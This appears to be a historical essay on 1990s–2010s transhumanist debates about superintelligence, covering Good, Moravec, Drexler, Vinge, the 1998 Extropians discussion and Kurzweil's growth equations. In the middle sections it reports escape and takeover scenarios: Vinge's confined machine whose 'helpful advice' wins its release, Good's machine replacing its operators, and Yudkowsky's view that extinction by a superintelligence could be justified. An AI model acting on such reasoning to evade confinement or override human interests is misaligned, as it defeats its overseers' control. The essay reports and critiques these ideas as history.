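# Transhumanist thought on AI risk from the 1990s to the 2010s: Bostrom, Kurzweil, Joy, Hughes and the Singularity Summits

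## Who were the transhumanists, and why did they expect thinking machines?

Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond human limits of lifespan, intelligence and body. The organised movement formed around 1990, largely over the internet, among programmers, philosophers, engineers and people who had arranged to have their bodies frozen at death. Longer life was the main attraction for many of them. They also expected machines to think better than people one day, perhaps within their own lifetimes. In the 1990s and 2000s, most of the sustained discussion of what such machines might do to humanity, including whether they might cause its extinction, took place among transhumanists and their critics.

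Transhumanists used "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in practically every field, so a chess computer doesn't qualify. "Uploading" meant copying a human mind into a computer by simulating its brain in detail. Some transhumanists hoped to escape death that way, and some saw it as another road to superhuman intelligence, since an uploaded mind might run faster than a biological brain. The "Singularity" was the rapid change they expected to follow greater-than-human intelligence. The mathematician John von Neumann had earlier used the word for the accelerating progress of ordinary technology. The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made superhuman minds central to the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

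### Why they expected it

The oldest of the arguments that persuaded them came from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. Call a machine "ultraintelligent" if it can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
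2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design machines better than itself, and those could design better ones again.
4. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

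Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen, which is too strong. A machine that can design a better machine starts a series of improvements, but that series can level off. If every round of redesign yields half the gain of the round before, the total gain never exceeds twice the first one. An explosion requires that the returns not shrink too quickly, and Good's argument includes no estimate of whether they would, or of how fast an explosion would be. Transhumanists later argued at length over whether to expect a "hard takeoff", in which machines go from human level to far beyond it in hours to months, or a "soft" one lasting years to decades. Good's 1965 argument is compatible with both.

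The condition in step 5 is odd because people are to learn how to control the machine from the machine itself, so they have to be able to trust its advice before they have any means of controlling it. Popular quotations tend to drop the condition. A web page of extracts, organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*, stops at the last invention that man need ever make. Good himself took the condition seriously. The most useful collection of his other remarks is a timeline by Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute and posted under the name lukeprog. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) records that Good had already written in 1959 that the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". In 1970 he explained why an off switch might not save anyone. The machine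 could recommend the appointment of its own operators, see that they were well paid, and later replace them with robots. He wanted an association to study the problem, and hoped that by 1980 people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly.

Yet the 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building such a machine early. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a similar argument in *Mind Children* (1988), in a passage that lukeprog quotes. Moravec conceded that intelligent machines threaten our existence, but argued that an unstoppable virus or a large asteroid will come sooner or later, and that a culture that grows quickly has a better chance of surviving it. The idea that the machines could end humanity was therefore present from the start, along with the conviction that people should build them anyway.

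Good also judged it more probable than not that somebody would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, but the argument doesn't depend on the date. Transhumanists who wanted a better estimate could turn to Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University and had spent his career trying to make robots see.

His method was to find one piece of the nervous system that engineers had more or less reproduced, measure the computing power this took, and scale up. The piece he chose was the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which picks out edges and movement before passing signals to the brain. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave the sum. The retina handles about ten images a second, each with a million points. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one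 point. That makes:

100 instructions × 1,000,000 points × 10 images per second = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS, where one MIPS is a million instructions per second. The human brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the whole brain should take 100,000 × 1,000 = 100 million MIPS.

Moravec then asked when that much computing power would be cheap. In 1998 the largest supercomputers were already within a factor of a hundred of it, but he doubted that anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to do what any human can do. He thought human-like machines would make economic sense once their "brains" cost about $1,000. Computer performance had doubled every two years after the war, every 18 months in the 1980s, and about every 12 months by the late 1990s. A good workstation of the mid-1990s managed 100 MIPS, a millionth of the target, so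 reaching it would take about twenty doublings. That meant twenty years at one doubling a year, or thirty at one every 18 months, and Moravec predicted that the power would be cheap enough in the 2020s.

Moravec's forecast date depends surprisingly little on his estimate of the brain's computing power. If the brain needs a hundred times more power than he thought, computers need fewer than seven extra doublings to match it, which delays the date by seven to ten years. His cross-check of the estimate is weaker than it looks. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, processed moves at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's estimate for a whole brain. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. That may be right, but nobody had measured the fraction independently, and Moravec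 could have found a tenth or a hundredth plausible too.

Moravec's figure of 100 million MIPS assumed efficient programs that imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. It works out at 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. Uploading a mind, which means copying the neurons in detail, would need more computing power.

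His dates had also moved a good deal. Moravec (1978), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, thought that the gap between computers and brains could close in ten years, with human equivalence "perhaps by the next decade". He later set out the whole sequence himself, in Moravec (2004), *Robot Predictions Evolution*:

| When he made the estimate | Operations per second needed | When the hardware would arrive |
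|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | In about ten years, given an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme |
| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | In about 20 years, given the sort of effort that went into weapons laboratories |
| Mid-1980s, for *Mind Children* | 10 trillion | By about 2020 or 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
| 1990s, for his book *Robot* | 100 trillion (the 100 million MIPS above) | By about 2030, in a $1,000 computer |

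The early rows depended on money that never came, so they aren't plain misses. From the mid-1980s on Moravec relied only on the falling price of computing, and that version has done fairly well. In 2025 a graphics card for home computers, at about $2,000, could perform roughly 100 trillion arithmetic operations a second. (The comparison is loose, because a graphics card does simple sums in parallel and Moravec was counting the instructions of a general-purpose computer.)

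Moravec recalled that his doctoral adviser, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought the computers of the early 1970s were already fast enough and that AI needed only a few theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec replied by citing the record of his own field. Programs at 1 MIPS could follow a white line, at 10 MIPS they could track a patch of grey, and at 100 MIPS they could follow a road. As computers became more powerful, learning from examples replaced hand-written rules. He also described large computers at a factory that would process huge training sets and then copy the results into many smaller machines. This record is evidence that AI had been short of computing power, but it can't show that enough computing power would be sufficient for a mind.

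The engineer K. Eric Drexler described what technology might allow once it reached the limits of physics. His *Engines of Creation* (1986) proposed molecular nanotechnology, in which machines the size of molecules would build objects atom by atom. According to *The Ultimate Manufacturing Technology*, a history by the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, the book used the name "assemblers" for machines that could build almost anything the laws of nature allow. Assemblers that copied themselves were "replicators", and "disassemblers" would take a structure apart to record where its atoms had been. He cited living cells as proof that molecular machines can work.

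This book had obvious appeal for people who hoped for superintelligence and uploading. Assemblers could build microscopic computers far denser than any chip, and a disassembler sounds like a tool for reading a brain. Drexler also wrote about AI, chiefly as a way to automate engineering design, and expected AI and nanotechnology to speed each other up. He thought commercial and military competition would eventually produce the most powerful technologies, though he would not predict when. He also thought a local ban would only drive the work underground or abroad.

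Drexler also warned that runaway replicators might consume the living world, a scenario that became known as "grey goo". The Foresight Institute admits that this image put many scientists off. Drexler later replaced the swarms of replicators in his proposal with a desktop factory about the size of a microwave oven. Progress towards either has been slow. In 1996 Foresight announced a prize of $250,000 for anyone who built both a nanoscale robotic arm and a nanoscale computing device to its specifications, and twenty years later nobody had claimed it. Of the three arguments, Drexler's has the least progress to support it so far, but in the 1990s many transhumanists feared nanotechnology at least as much as AI.

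### The organisations and the people in them

The names of a few organisations come up again and again in this story:

- **Foresight Institute (1986).** Drexler and his colleagues set it up when *Engines of Creation* came out, to promote nanotechnology and prevent its misuse.
- **Extropy Institute (early 1990s).** The philosopher Max More and the lawyer Tom Bell, who wrote as T. O. Morrow, founded it; the Extropians' mailing list started in 1991.
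- **World Transhumanist Association (1998).** The philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce wanted a broader and more academic transhumanism than the Extropians'.
- **Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, or SIAI (2000).** Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, and two backers founded it to build a superhuman AI, before its attention turned to the dangers. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013.
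- **Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (2004).** Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes started this think tank, which became the base of Hughes's politics.
- **Future of Humanity Institute (2005).** Bostrom ran it at the University of Oxford, where it studied human enhancement and threats to human survival until it closed on 16 April 2024.

The movement was smaller than its six organisations suggest, because the same people were involved in several of them. Bostrom helped found three. According to Ough (2025), in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the Swedish neuroscientist Anders Sandberg all belonged to the Extropians' online community in the 1990s. When Bostrom got his Oxford institute, with a grant that covered a few people for three years, Sandberg was one of his first hires, and the two lodged in the same house for a time. Drexler, whom Ough also counts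 as an Extropian, joined them later. Yudkowsky stayed outside the university but later wrote with Bostrom.

Members of this circle also reviewed and publicized one another's work. Moravec reviewed *Engines of Creation* for *Technology Review* the year it appeared. His retina paper came out in the first issue of the *Journal of Transhumanism*, and Bostrom (1998), in *ANNOUNCEMENT*, told the Extropians' list about it and invited readers to join the World Transhumanist Association. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, worked from estimates of the brain's processing power and the trend in hardware, much as Moravec had, and expected superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century. In May 2000 the first post on Foresight's new blog announced a paper by Yudkowsky on how to build a self-modifying AI. A reader who found the same forecast in several of these places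 could easily mistake it for several independent forecasts.

The transhumanists were a small circle, but they disagreed, mostly about politics. The Extropians were largely libertarian. More's statement of their principles included "spontaneous order", which arises from free exchange without a planner, and they tended to see the state as the chief obstacle to a better future. The technoprogressives, whose best-known voice was Hughes, were on the left. They wanted the same longer lives and sharper minds, but they also wanted governments to test the technologies for safety and make sure the poor got them too. The Singularitarians, including Yudkowsky, cared mainly about the Singularity itself. They thought that if a superintelligence was coming, almost everything else would depend on the outcome, including the issues the libertarians and the left were fighting over.

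Some people moved between these camps. Yudkowsky argued for years on the Extropians' list, and Bostrom worked with all three camps without fitting neatly into any. But the labels matter, because critics have often assumed that everyone who worried about superintelligence shared the libertarianism of the early mailing list. Hughes, for one, spent much of his career arguing against that libertarianism.

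Bill Joy, the chief scientist of the large computer maker Sun Microsystems, belonged to none of these groups. He came to the subject by reading Moravec, Drexler and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He found their forecasts believable enough that in April 2000 he publicly called for an end to some of the research.

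## What did the Extropians say about the dangers of AI in the 1990s?

Vernor Vinge, a novelist who taught mathematics at San Diego State University, warned a technical audience before Joy did that its work might end the human race. In March 1993 he told a symposium sponsored by NASA that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He had first published the idea ten years earlier in the magazine *Omni*, according to his own list of his writings, *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. The Extropians argued about the 1993 essay on their mailing list for two weeks in September 1998.

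### Vinge's warning

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build a superhumanly intelligent computer. A large network, together with its users, might "wake up". The links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to improve the brain. The first three routes depended largely on better hardware, which had improved so steadily that Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave dates because the writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things "in thirty years" for thirty years.

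Vinge also described what people would see if he was wrong. At a workshop in 1992, most participants had agreed with Moravec that hardware to match the brain was ten to forty years away, but a minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed. If so, the brain might be ten billion times more powerful than computers were. In that case, Vinge expected hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. Clock speeds did stall in the middle of that decade, but manufacturers added more processors and total computing power kept growing.

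Vinge thought that Good had described the runaway growth of machine intelligence clearly but hadn't pursued its worst consequences. Such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Humanity's physical extinction was one possible result, but Vinge wasn't sure it was the most frightening one, and he pointed to how people treat animals. Minds roughly equal to ours might survive as parts of much larger ones, some only processing signals and others so devoted to a single task that we would put them in a mental hospital.

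Drexler had suggested that people could physically confine such machines, or build rules into them, and examine their results before using them. Vinge rejected both ideas. He explained why confinement would fail by asking the reader to imagine being locked in a house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. At that ratio, a year of the prisoner's thinking takes about 32 seconds of the masters' time. Vinge had little doubt that within a few years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that incidentally led to its release.

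This argument works only if the masters act on the advice. They have some reason to, since a machine whose advice nobody takes isn't worth building. But Vinge didn't explain why they couldn't run the machine more slowly, or spend a month checking each suggestion. Speed alone also wouldn't give the machine facts about the outside world that it couldn't observe.

Vinge argued against built-in rules mainly because he thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competitors would choose the dangerous version. Similarly, he thought that every advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that a country that bans it only ensures that someone else gets it first. He supported these predictions about governments and companies only by pointing to the size of the incentives.

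Vinge thought people could neither prevent nor confine superhuman intelligence, so he looked for a safer way to reach it. He proposed "intelligence amplification", which meant improving human minds with computers and networks. For example, he suggested letting human-computer teams compete in chess tournaments and treating the internet as a combined human and machine tool. He expected this route to be easier than AI because it starts with a mind that already works, and it would let people take part in the change themselves.

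Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was clearly safer, but he admitted that he couldn't. A reader of his draft had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution have made people treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced human one. He was sure only that these projects deserved consideration and might give people more options.

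### The debate of September 1998

Robin Hanson, an economist then at the University of California, Berkeley, thought conversations about the Singularity wandered too much to test anything. He therefore invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version of it, as he explained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge answered them, and an open debate followed on the Extropians' list from 6 to 20 September. Hanson had also invited Good, Moravec, Drexler and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, but none of them was among the thirteen. Most of the commenters were transhumanists or science-fiction writers, yet many of them thought Vinge had gone too far.

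Hanson's own comment addressed the step in Good's argument where machines design better machines. He wrote that people who expect an explosion often picture an engineer making itself 1% smarter, and assume that the task stays equally hard as the engineer improves. He thought it could well get harder, because engineers make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable ideas first, and later years of study add less. Factory workers improve quickly at a new job, then more slowly. Computers had been making chip engineers more capable for decades, but chips weren't improving any faster, because they had become harder to design.

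Hanson gave no figures, but an invented example shows how much depends on this. Suppose that each step makes the designer 1% faster, and that the first step takes a month. If every step is equally hard, the second takes 1/1.01 months, the third takes 1/1.01² months, and so on. The endless series adds up to:

1 ÷ (1 − 1/1.01) = 101 months

Infinitely many improvements would fit into less than nine years, which in practice means that the designer would hit some physical limit before then. The outcome changes completely if each step is also slightly harder than the one before:

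| How much harder each step gets | Length of the 101st step | What happens to the designer's speed |
|---|---|---|
| No harder | About 11 days | It grows without limit within 101 months |
| 1% harder | One month | It doubles about every 70 months |
| 2% harder | About 2.7 months | Each doubling takes about twice as long as the last |

In this example, a difference of one or two per cent in difficulty determines whether progress is explosive or slow, and nobody in 1998 had measured that difficulty for a mind that redesigns itself. Hanson's examples are good evidence that improvements get harder, but weaker evidence that a self-improving machine would slow down, because the students and engineers in them kept the same brains throughout.

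Max More of the Extropy Institute doubted two assumptions that he found in Vinge. One was that superintelligence would follow quickly and almost automatically once machines reached the human level. More had no doubt that they would reach it, but he pointed out that humans already have human-level intelligence and their cognitive scientists hadn't yet worked out how to make anyone much smarter. He saw no reason why an AI with the same abilities should do better just by thinking faster. Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, made a similar point about hardware. If people could already model a small insect's mind, and had computers a million times faster in forty years, they might only get "a lot of very fast insects".

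More also disputed the assumption that everything would change within hours, days or at most a few weeks of a superintelligence appearing. He argued that even a very clever machine would have to wait for experiments to finish, and would need money and the cooperation of people and companies that worked at their usual pace. Businesses had used computers for decades before anyone could see much effect on productivity. He expected "a Surge, not a Singularity", with great improvements in intelligence taking years, decades or even centuries.

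He thought a few fast minds would make little difference. He allowed that millions of them working together would bring "impressively swift improvements", though still no sudden break. This is the weak point in his case, because software is easy to copy and the first human-level AI could become a large workforce as soon as somebody had enough computers to run it. His point about waiting for the physical world is stronger, because it applies however many copies there are.

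*Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998) records an argument on the list over whether faster computers would speed up progress at all. Vinge had reasoned by analogy that people can try things out in their heads much faster than natural selection can in the world, and that computers would run such simulations faster still. Hanson replied that human progress had sped up enormously over a hundred thousand years although brains had become no faster, and that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without speeding up progress much. Hal Finney, a programmer, thought there wasn't yet enough computing power for anyone to notice the effect. He suggested that once machines did most of the world's thinking, progress might depend on how many of them there were.

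Hanson answered that even on that assumption the economy might double every two years, and he wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge. The world economy of the 1990s took about twenty years to double. Growth ten times as fast would have disrupted almost every institution on Earth, so even the sceptical position in this debate allowed for drastic change.

The most extreme forecast came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who turned 19 that month. He had written that if computers of human ability did the research, they might take two years to double their own speed, then one year, then six months, and so on, so that computing power would become infinite after four years. Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930, yet computers had not begun to improve three times as fast. He added that no one would expect doubling the number of chip researchers to double the pace of improvement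 the next year.

Yudkowsky then said that he had meant the calculation only to illustrate positive feedback, but his actual forecast was no more cautious. With enough computing power to match a brain and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he thought he could build a machine with superhuman scientific ability within five years. He expected the Singularity to follow between an hour and a year later. He explained why he believed it would happen at all: "Because I, personally, think I can do it." Hanson had asked for a mechanism that others could check, and Yudkowsky's confidence in his own ability did not provide one. The two were still arguing about the speed of takeoff in 2008.

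Bostrom commented that people were using the word "singularity" for three separate claims. "Verticality" was the claim that progress would become extremely fast, "superintelligence" that minds far beyond ours would exist, and "unpredictability" that nobody could know what the world would be like afterwards. Bostrom was inclined to accept the first two and reject the third.

Bostrom pointed out that if people can't know anything about what follows the Singularity, they can't know whether their actions now will make the outcome better or worse, and so they have no reason to try to steer it. But he thought they could know some things. A superintelligence would probably spread into space at a large fraction of the speed of light, and its makers could influence its values, which would help people predict its behaviour.

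Hanson disliked the claim of unpredictability just as much. Vinge had compared people trying to understand superhuman minds with goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and that groups of people already manage systems that no single member understands. Sandberg worried that too many conversations ended with someone saying that nobody could predict anything after the Singularity, much as a believer might end an argument by appealing to the will of God.

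Vinge partly conceded in his written reply. He said that his intuition still favoured the strong claim, but that a more level-headed view like Hanson's had come to seem more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years. On 16 September, in *Selected posts*, he reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued, and that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier ones. The second claim is much weaker than saying that people can't understand such progress, and few of the thirteen would have disputed it.

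Vinge (2007) later wrote in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* that events after the Singularity were as unimaginable to us "as opera is to a flatworm".

Hanson took the two points as a sign that his experiment had failed. Hanson (1998), in *Singularity: Vinge responds*, began with "O.K. Uncle". He wrote that Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come with superhuman minds, and wasn't willing to defend his opinions about how soon or how fast. That was a little harsh, because Vinge had just ranked the outcomes he considered likely. A very hard takeoff, starting in networks of many small computers, came first. No Singularity at all, because programmers never learn to manage complex software, came second. Amplified human intelligence tied for third with a gentle merging of humanity and its machines into a kind of super-organism. But Hanson had a point, because Vinge gave no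 argument for the ranking.

Yudkowsky thought that Hanson had set up the debate badly. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman* (1998), he argued that Vinge's idea was correct but too abstract to test, and that people could argue usefully only about a specific AI design. In a second message with the same title, he complained that Hanson was treating the Singularity as a concept in Vinge's mind rather than as an event that would happen to a civilisation.

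Yudkowsky had a point, since what Vinge meant hardly matters if the question is what will happen to the Earth. But Hanson had noticed a real problem. Each defender of the Singularity relied on a different mechanism, such as nanotechnology, uploading or self-improving software, so an objection to one mechanism left the defenders of the others as confident as before.

### How worried were the members?

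An archive of the list holds about 130,000 messages from some 2,000 people over roughly eight years. Its great advantage over memoirs is that the posts are dated and were written without hindsight. The archive can establish that members argued openly about catastrophe by 1998, and what they said, but not how many of them were worried. It doesn't record what silent readers thought, and a handful of people who posted every day can make their own worry look widespread. A search for posts about danger also misses whatever else the list was discussing.

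In threads about nanotechnology, some Extropians came closer to despair than to the dismissal of risks that James Hughes later accused them of. The danger they discussed most concretely there was the release of self-copying machines, either by accident ("grey goo") or as a weapon ("red goo"). The proposed defence was an "active shield", sometimes called "blue goo". Finney (1999) described it in *Re: Re Active Shield concepts* as a population of tiny robots spread through the environment that would act like an immune system and destroy harmful ones.

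On 6 February 1998 Porter sent the list *Active shields / grey goo URLs*, a set of links on both topics that included a chapter of Drexler's *Engines of Creation*. Later that month members argued about whether defences could keep up with weapons in general. Wei Dai's *Re: spears versus shields*, sent on 27 February, imagined a suit of cooperating nanomachines that would block attacks and move its wearer out of danger. In the same thread, Bobby Martin suggested that nanomachines could keep a running record of the brain in several tough containers around the body, and perhaps send updates to a central site.

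Sandberg was less reassured, and wrote the next day that anonymity might protect people from direct attacks but not from weapons of mass destruction. When Michael Lorrey claimed that personal defences could handle nearly any personal threat, Sandberg asked him what would protect someone in daily life from half a tonne of explosives, or from a surprise attack with nuclear weapons or "killer nanites". Dai's suit and Martin's backups would at best save the individuals who had them, not a whole city.

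On 5 January 1999, in *Re: Major Technologies*, Yudkowsky called active shields "a pipe dream". He thought the shields might cope with malfunctioning machines but would always lose to military red goo. He expected researchers at the Foresight Institute or Zyvex, a company working on molecular nanotechnology, to naively publish their results, after which someone would destroy the Earth.

He also argued that a country could develop nanotechnology with less warning to its rivals than nuclear weapons give, and would gain more by striking first. The threat of retaliation would then not keep the peace, and a nuclear power that felt threatened might attack before its rival was ready. Billy Brown, the member he was answering, replied that the Foresight people took the danger seriously and had thought hard about how to avoid it. Brown also believed that a nuclear war would at worst set industry back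 to its pre-Second World War level for a couple of decades, and that the Singularity would still come. Yudkowsky found this reassuring up to a point, but asked everyone on the list "not to deliberately start a nuclear war".

The next day, in *Re: Major Technologies*, Sandberg replied that he and a colleague were analysing active shields, and that the problem was trickier than the list's earlier debate had suggested. He called both effective red goo and an effective immune system "rather nontrivial". His was the most sensible contribution to the thread, because Yudkowsky had assumed that the weapon would work and the defence wouldn't, though nobody had built either.

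Nuclear weapons made the defenders' position worse. In another post that month, Sandberg quoted a member who remembered pointing out that no proposed shield could withstand them and being told, "That's not fair." Forrest Bishop suggested sheer bulk as one defence, arguing that all the nuclear weapons in the world would barely dent Mount Everest.

### Hostile and indifferent machines

Members worried about AI too, but they disagreed more about whether it was a threat. In his comment on Vinge, the physicist Michael Nielsen questioned the assumption that a superintelligent machine would take control. He observed that the physicist Richard Feynman never ran for president, and that very intelligent machines might also have no wish to run other people's lives. They might not want the same resources as people either, just as people and bacteria mostly don't compete, though both have a claim to be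 the dominant species on Earth.

Vinge liked the comparison, but he feared that even if the greatest minds left for somewhere more interesting, "second and third rate superhumans" might stay with us. The comparison is also too optimistic. Bacteria survive us because they live everywhere and multiply fast, and human beings would have neither advantage over a machine. Our position would be closer to that of large wild animals, which have lost most of their land to people who mostly bore them no ill will.

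Sandberg doubted that any one technology would give its first owner power over everyone else. The owner would need a large enough lead to detect and stop every rival project, and would have to be willing to do so even if desperate opponents struck back. The United States had not managed this with nuclear weapons. He expected superintelligence to arrive amid early prototypes and competing groups, which would make such a lead unlikely.

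The argument about speed bears on the argument about danger. If machines take decades to go from human level to far beyond it, as More thought they might, Sandberg's competing groups have time to catch up with whoever is ahead. If they take an hour, the prototypes don't help much. In his reply to Sandberg, Vinge combined the two worries by imagining two countries with military AI programmes, each convinced that whoever reached superintelligence first would win for good. They would spy on each other and take greater and greater risks as the race entered its final hours. A hard takeoff in those conditions, he wrote, "might be a real extinction event". He thought a soft takeoff would be far safer, and hoped for one.

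Yudkowsky's position was stranger than any of these. In the 1998 comments he warned that "my first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity". He admitted that he didn't know whether superintelligences improve the species that create them or take them apart for their atoms. But he thought a superintelligence would be better than people at working out what was right, so if it exterminated us, it would have reasons that we would accept if we were clever enough. This argument assumes that moral truths exist and that a superintelligence would act on them once it found them. Yudkowsky recognized the first assumption and granted that if it was false he might be "suicidally wrong", but he was willing to take the chance.

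Fear of nanotechnology made Yudkowsky more willing to pursue superintelligence. In a gloomy post in January 1999, he wrote that red goo, meaning nanotechnology used as a weapon, would probably come soon and that nothing would stop it. He thought humanity's main hope was "a quick kill via AI", by which he meant reaching superintelligence before anyone could use the weapons. He planned to oversee a public programming project on the scale of Linux, the free operating system, and thought he couldn't spend long preparing because Zyvex, a nanotechnology company, wouldn't wait.

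The plan made sense only if the weapons were close and the AI was likely to be the smaller danger. Nanotechnology of that kind still doesn't exist, so nobody was close to building the weapons Yudkowsky was hurrying to beat. On the second condition, Brown, who asked where he could sign up, wanted to make sure that the AI would still have "a decent chance of being sane" if a truck hit Yudkowsky halfway through. Yudkowsky answered that sanity was mostly a matter of not doing stupid things. He believed that he had already written down most of the major precautions, and that others could probably build a sane AI without him by consulting his web page.

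## Why did Ray Kurzweil expect the outcome to be good?

Ray Kurzweil's books sold well and took the idea of superintelligence to a far larger audience than the Extropians' mailing list did. Kurzweil, an American inventor, had built a reading machine for the blind and an early speech-recognition system. He expected machines to match human intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity to come in 2045. He thought people would be much better off as a result, because they would cure disease, reverse ageing and end poverty.

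Kurzweil believed that technology improves at a predictable rate and that people would put the new machines into their own bodies and brains. He therefore expected superintelligence to be an improved form of humanity rather than a rival to it. He still saw dangers, and he wrote a whole chapter about them and called some existential.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, started from a feedback loop. People use each generation of tools to make the next, so toolmaking speeds up as the tools improve. He thought biological evolution had worked the same way since the first cells, and that human technology continued the process.

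His best evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. For each machine, he plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The points curved upwards on a scale where steady exponential growth makes a straight line. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and it was doubling about every year by the time he wrote.

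The machines on the chart used five technologies in turn: electromechanical parts, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil argued that each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off. Each time one levelled off, another took over, so computing kept improving. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, described only the fifth technology. He expected it to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made from carbon nanotubes, to take over.

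Kurzweil also claimed that the rate of technical progress of every kind doubled every decade. By this reckoning, the twenty-first century would contain about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The evidence for this claim is much weaker, because nobody has a unit for measuring progress in general. *The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005), his best-known book, combined fifteen lists of important events in the history of life and technology and showed that the gaps between events had shrunk steadily. But people who draw up such lists know the recent past in more detail. They give the World Wide Web its own entry but may group ten thousand years of improvements in stone tools into one. Combining the lists doesn't remove this bias, because all fifteen share it.

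The appendix to the book, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), contains the mathematics. It begins with two equations:

V = c₁W

dW/dt = c₂V

V is the power of computers, in calculations per second for a given amount of money. W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers, t is time, and dW/dt is the rate at which that knowledge grows. The constants c₁ and c₂ set the strength of each effect. According to the first equation, more knowledge gives better computers. According to the second, better computers add to knowledge faster. Together they give:

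dW/dt = c₁c₂W, and therefore W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t)

W₀ is the knowledge at the start, and e is a fixed number, about 2.72. Knowledge and computing power both grow like money at compound interest, with a constant doubling time.

Kurzweil's chart showed the doubling time getting shorter, so he added N, the resources that people spend on computing. He assumed that N also grows exponentially, from a starting level c₃ at a rate c₄:

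N = c₃e^(c₄t)

dW/dt = c₂NV

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄) × e^(c₄t)]

Here "exp" means e raised to the power of whatever is in the brackets. Kurzweil called the result double exponential growth because that exponent is now growing exponentially too.

Kurzweil's result depends almost entirely on the assumption that a given amount of computing always yields the same amount of new knowledge, however much people already know. Hanson had questioned this kind of assumption in the debate over Vinge's essay. If knowledge instead becomes harder to find in proportion to the amount already found, then dW/dt = c₂V/W = c₁c₂, a constant, and knowledge grows linearly. If spending still grows exponentially, knowledge does too, but only for as long as spending keeps rising that way. Kurzweil called his version conservative because independent improvements to chips and programs multiply one another's effects. That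 is a fair point, but he never measured whether this effect outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new knowledge.

Kurzweil's equations describe double exponential growth, which becomes enormous but stays finite at every date. He considered equations that reach infinity but rejected them because he found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge with finite matter and energy. By "Singularity" he meant change so fast and deep that it breaks with all earlier history. The historian Michael Bess, in *Appendix L*, took him to mean that progress would double in fourteen years, then in seven more, and so on. Bess objected that such ever-shorter doublings soon become absurd. Infinitely many would fit into 28 years, since 14 + 7 + 3.5 + … comes to 28. This is a good objection to some forecasts, including the one Yudkowsky gave the Extropians, but it doesn't apply to Kurzweil's equations.

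### How he got to 2029 and 2045

To turn the law into dates, Kurzweil fitted a curve to the twentieth-century machines. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, then:

S = 10^[6 × (20.4/6)^((year − 1900)/100) − 11]

This puts S at 0.00001 in 1900 and about 2.5 billion in 2000. He then needed a figure for the brain. In 2001 he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which makes 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In 2005 he used 10¹⁶, a hundred times Moravec's estimate. He thought that a simulation of every neuron in detail would need 10¹⁹. The curve gives these dates:

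| What a buyer gets | Price | Year |
|---|---|---|
| The computing power of one human brain | $1,000 | About 2023 |
| The computing power of one human brain | One cent | About 2037 |
| The computing power of ten billion human brains | $1,000 | About 2049 |

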